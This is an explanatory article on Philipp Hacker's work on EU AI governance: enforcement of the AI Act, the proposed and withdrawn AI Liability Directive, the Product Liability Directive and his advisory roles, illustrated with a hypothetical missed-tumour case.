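In early 2026, Hacker discussed enforcement of the AI Act at a briefing by the Science Media Center Germany. He supported the German government's plan to make the Federal Network Agency the main contact for companies, working with specialist regulators in fields such as medical devices and finance. But he objected to giving a new chamber at the agency responsibility for sensitive areas such as biometrics and law enforcement. He argued that the AI Act assigns these areas to data protection authorities, so this arrangement might breach EU law. He also called for proper funding for regulators, since an underfunded authority cannot advise the companies it supervises.

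The Commission had proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Hacker backed its plan to give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, power over certain high-risk systems built on those models. If one company supplied both a chatbot and a résumé tool, a single authority could then examine both.

He was more critical of a planned GDPR exception for sensitive data, such as health records. He agreed that developers need a lawful way to train medical AI on health data, provided there are good safeguards. But the proposal also covered the use of finished systems, where he saw no comparable need. Under the proposal, a government could feed large amounts of sensitive data into an AI system to act against individuals, although the law would still stop it from doing the same with ordinary software.

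The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the high-risk rules and banned "nudifier" systems, which create sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the briefing, Hacker had cited the debate over such images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, as a central example for the revision. He also wanted the duty to label deepfakes to take effect that summer as planned.

Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to recruitment tools from August 2026. The Commission's proposal allowed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The delay gives companies time to prepare, and Christiane Wendehorst, who also spoke at the briefing, pointed out that the technical standards they needed were not ready. But the delay also leaves a gap in the use-based approach that Hacker favours.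 The chatbot developer's duties already apply, while an applicant whom the résumé tool rejects must for now rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, and faces the problems of proof that Hacker described in 2018.

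## The AI liability study and advice to public institutions

Problems of proof also arise when an AI system injures someone. Suppose a hospital uses software to search lung scans for tumours. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was already visible on that scan. By then the patient needs harsher treatment, and she wants compensation.

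Under fault-based liability, she must show that someone breached a duty and that the breach harmed her. The radiologist may have acted reasonably in trusting a tool with a good record. The manufacturer may have trained the software carelessly, but the evidence is in its files. Even its engineers may not be able to explain why a complex model missed this tumour.

Causation is hard to prove even if the patient finds the mistake. Suppose that software trained on poor data misses 100 out of 1,000 tumours, and that a well-trained version would have missed 60 of those 100. Then 40 patients missed an early diagnosis because of the carelessness, but nobody can tell which 40. Each of the 100 can show only a 40 percent chance that she is one of them. Even a court that requires only that causation be more likely than not would reject all 100 claims.

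### The two proposals of 2022

The European Commission proposed two directives in September 2022. One, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault-based claims. It left national law to define fault and damage, but changed how victims could prove their case. Once a claimant had made her claim plausible, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, even before she sued. The order had to be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

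The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation. The patient would have to show that the manufacturer had breached a relevant duty, such as the AI Act's requirements for training data, and that the missed tumour had harmed her. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the software's result, the court would presume that it had. To rebut this presumption, the manufacturer would have to prove that a well-trained version would also have missed the tumour. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

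The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive of October 2024, which makes manufacturers liable without fault and expressly covers software. The patient must show that the software was defective and that the defect harmed her. The directive has its own disclosure rules, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. It covers death, injury, loss of data and damage to property, but not purely financial loss or damage to property used only for work.

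### Hacker's critique

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), Hacker called the Commission's approach "half-hearted". In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for high-risk AI and, for other AI systems, a rule requiring defendants to show that they were not at fault. The Commission mainly proposed disclosure and narrow presumptions.

Hacker considers the contrast between the two directives fictional, because the Product Liability Directive is only "supposedly" strict. A claimant must still show a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people could expect. For software, showing a defect often comes close to showing that the developers took too little care. Under what Hacker calls truly strict liability, the patient would only have to show that the software's error harmed her.

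He also objects to having two directives. The AI Liability Directive covered only AI, so a victim might choose the wrong rules if a company advertised ordinary software as AI. Hacker would let the victim rely on the company's public statements. He would prefer a single regulation, which applies directly in every member state, whereas each state must turn a directive into national law and may do so differently. But he expected most governments to resist because they wanted to keep their own liability systems.

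His most original criticism is that the liability drafts borrow risk categories from the AI Act. The Act classifies types of systems by their danger to society, while liability law deals with individual victims. Hacker imagines a country of one million people in which an AI application seriously harms only five. If each of the five loses a million euros, the average loss per citizen is five euros. A legislator might reasonably not classify the application as high-risk, but the five still need compensation. He found that the drafts left out self-driving cars, emotion recognition and most insurance pricing.

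The proposal's special rules also did not apply when a person made the final decision after receiving advice from an AI system, an exception that might have excluded the patient's claim. The Commission reasoned that such cases were no harder to prove than those without AI. Hacker replied that people tend to trust machine advice too much, and that companies could avoid the rules by having an employee approve every result. Cristina Frattone suggests in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that courts could have narrowed the exception. In a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice had already considered how heavily a later decision relied on the score.

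Hacker welcomed much of the product liability proposal, including its extension to suppliers of training data. He supported an exemption for free software that volunteers write outside a business. But he wanted companies that build such code into their products to be liable for its bugs, which would give them a reason to check it.

### Which systems should face strict liability

Hacker divides high-risk systems according to whether they are supposed to harm anyone. Medical software and self-driving cars are not, so he would apply truly strict liability to them. Credit scoring, however, necessarily disadvantages some people. If lenders had to compensate everyone they rejected, they would pay even applicants who could never have repaid the loan. Hacker would therefore only presume a defect and causation in such cases, and the lender could rebut both.

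The patient's position differs considerably under the four sets of rules:

| Rules | Possible defendant | What she must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault-based liability | Hospital, radiologist or manufacturer | A breach of duty that caused the harm |
| Proposed AI Liability Directive, if the exception did not apply | The same | A breach, its likely influence on the result, and harm from the missed tumour |
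| Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm, with help from presumptions |
| Hacker's strict liability | Mainly the manufacturer | Harm from the software's error |

In the numerical example, strict liability would help all 100 patients harmed by a late diagnosis. It would also spare courts the impossible task of identifying the 40 victims of poor training.

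However, Hacker's proposal could discourage the use of safer technology. If radiologists working alone missed 120 out of 1,000 tumours and well-trained software cut that number to 60, the software's manufacturer would have to pay for all 60, while a hospital without software would pay only for its doctors' careless mistakes. If the manufacturer passed on the cost, some hospitals might keep the less accurate method. This is a serious problem for the proposal, though a cap on damages could reduce it.

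Hacker would also exempt small and medium-sized companies from strict liability and apply only the presumptions to them. This protects start-ups, but it makes a patient's rights depend on the size of a manufacturer she did not choose. Compulsory insurance would be fairer to her, if small companies could afford it.

He would generally keep ordinary fault-based liability for consumers who use AI. He also wants "safe harbours", which are clear and, if possible, numerical standards, so that companies know when they have done enough. He would treat some environmentally wasteful designs as defective.

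### The study for the European Parliament

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked for a further assessment of the AI Liability Directive, and the Parliament's research service published Hacker's study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, on 19 September 2024. Hacker criticised the Commission for examining too few options and for cutting short its cost-benefit analysis, particularly for strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the neglected options included a regulation, strict liability with caps on damages, and a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof. Hacker also criticised the Commission for leaving out AI's energy and water consumption.

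He proposed a wider category of "high-impact" systems, which would include all high-risk systems, general-purpose AI, self-driving cars and other transport systems, and insurance beyond life and health cover. LexBlog also reports that he wanted to add five harms to those in the Product Liability Directive: discrimination, violations of fundamental rights, damage to professional property, purely financial loss and environmental effects.

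Hacker's proposal to cover discrimination matters to a job applicant rejected by a résumé tool. She has suffered no injury and lost no property or data, so the Product Liability Directive does not help her. Under the proposal, she could use the rules on disclosure and causation in a discrimination claim. But the AI Liability Directive left the definition of damage to national law, as MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* points out, so her compensation could still depend on where she lived.

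Hacker changed his position by including general-purpose AI. In his article, he had wanted the liability rules for high-risk systems to cover such models only in specific high-risk uses. By 2024, however, the final AI Act had created separate duties for the most powerful models. He now proposed that courts should presume that a breach of those safety duties caused the model's harmful output. If a company skipped the required tests and its model gave dangerous medical advice, the company would have to prove that the breach did not cause that advice. Commentary in MediaLaws raises the concern that providers cannot foresee every use, and describes a clear code of practice as essential for the proposal to work.

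Hacker also wanted companies to present evidence in a form that consumers and their lawyers could understand. To obtain the evidence, claimants who were not competitors would only have to show damage and the involvement of an AI system. This would help the patient, who cannot know what went wrong before she sees the files. MediaLaws warns that claimants could pass on trade secrets or become competitors later, so courts would need to strictly limit how people could use the material.

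Where several companies contributed to the damage, Hacker suggested presuming that they owed equal shares. If the patient recovered €90,000 from one of three companies, that company could claim €30,000 from each of the other two. He also suggested banning contracts that deprive companies further down the chain of this right. Otherwise a large model developer could use its bargaining power to make a small software firm pay all the compensation.

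The study discusses combining strict and fault-based liability. For systems that the AI Act bans outright, Hacker recommends either strict liability or presumptions that the defendant cannot rebut. For high-risk systems, he writes that strict liability could simplify compensation and encourage harm prevention, but could also lead to fewer useful products and more abusive lawsuits. MediaLaws criticises him for not showing how to balance these interests. His earlier article was more definite, distinguishing systems that should never harm anyone from those that inevitably disadvantage some people.

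His most far-reaching recommendation was to replace the directive with a software liability regulation. It would avoid disputes over whether a program counts as AI and give companies the same rules across the EU. Linklaters called a regulation and strict liability "extremely far-reaching and controversial", because both would interfere deeply with national law.

### The withdrawal of the directive

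In 2024–25 Hacker co-chaired a working group on AI liability for the European Parliament, according to the European New School of Digital Studies' *Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online history of the proposal, records that his study on AI liability was presented to the Legal Affairs Committee on 30 January 2025.

Twelve days later, on 11 February, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Governments including those of France, Italy and Denmark had reportedly objected to the draft. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, also linked the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify rules for business. He reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had pushed strongly for it. The announcement followed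 a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, but Frattone notes that the proposal was already in difficulty.

Axel Voss, the German MEP in charge of the file, called the plan a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). A week after the announcement, the Parliament's Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on liability rules. In May, however, the same committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025.

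The Legal Affairs Committee had meanwhile commissioned another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), which recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Like Hacker, Bertolini wants common European rules, but his solution is simpler for claimants. A patient, for example, would know whom to sue without having to work out how several companies had divided the work. Hacker's distinction between types of harm is more convincing for credit scoring and recruitment, where even a perfect system has to reject some people.

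The argument resumed in autumn 2026, as incidents involving AI agents drew attention to liability. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October, after MEPs had called for a revival. Stanciuc (2026) reported a split within the political centre in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One Green MEP rejected the claim that liability holds back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

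### Are the new product liability rules enough?

Industry groups had questioned the need for the AI Liability Directive well before its withdrawal. Boniface de Champris of the technology association CCIA Europe told Euronews (2024) that more rules were "likely unnecessary" after the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. Thomas Boué of BSA, which represents software companies, saw a significant overlap between the two liability directives. The consumer organisation BEUC disagreed and called the AI Liability Directive "the missing piece of the puzzle".

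A Liberal MEP reported hearing from many stakeholders that existing law covered every known case, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. This is weak evidence, because people who cannot find out why a system harmed them rarely bring a case, so few of these harms are among the known cases.

Mindy Duffourc makes a better argument in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. She observes that the proposal did not define fault for cases where an opaque medical system goes wrong, which is often the hardest question. National courts can adapt their existing rules, and she thinks harmonisation from below may work better than a European law. Her approach would allow for differences between legal systems, but someone would have to bring and pay for the first lawsuits.

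The Product Liability Directive may well be enough for the patient with the missed tumour in a claim against the manufacturer. It gives her access to evidence and makes her claim easier to prove, whereas the AI Liability Directive might have excluded her because a radiologist made the final decision. She still has to rely on national law for a claim against the hospital. The case for further rules is much stronger for the rejected job applicant, because product liability does not cover that loss.

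Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market from that day. The original text said "after 9 December", which the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected to "after 8 December". Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover software.

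Germany's Bundestag passed a new product liability law in October, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It replaces a law from 1989 and, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, will also let consumers claim for lost data.

Austria is late in implementing the directive, and as of 4 December its parliament had not received a government bill, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026). A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a state has put it into national law. An Austrian patient may therefore have to rely on the old rules for a while, though courts must interpret them in line with the directive as far as possible. This delay supports Hacker's case for a regulation, which would have applied in both countries on the same day.

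### Advisory roles in Berlin and Brussels

Hacker's profile at the European New School of Digital Studies lists two former posts with the German government, on its Task Force AI Governance and its Advisory Board on AI and Sustainability. In his research on both subjects, he has argued for simpler oversight and for attention to AI's climate effects.

The profile also lists Hacker as a current member of two bodies at the European Commission. One is the advisory expert forum for the Frontier AI Initiative, which aims to help Europe develop highly capable models.

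The other is the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. The Commission selected the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications across civil society, universities and industry. Members serve for two years and can renew their term once. They write opinions and recommendations when either body asks, including on technical standards and problems in applying the Act. The forum cannot fine companies or change the law. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the Act, and amendments need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council.
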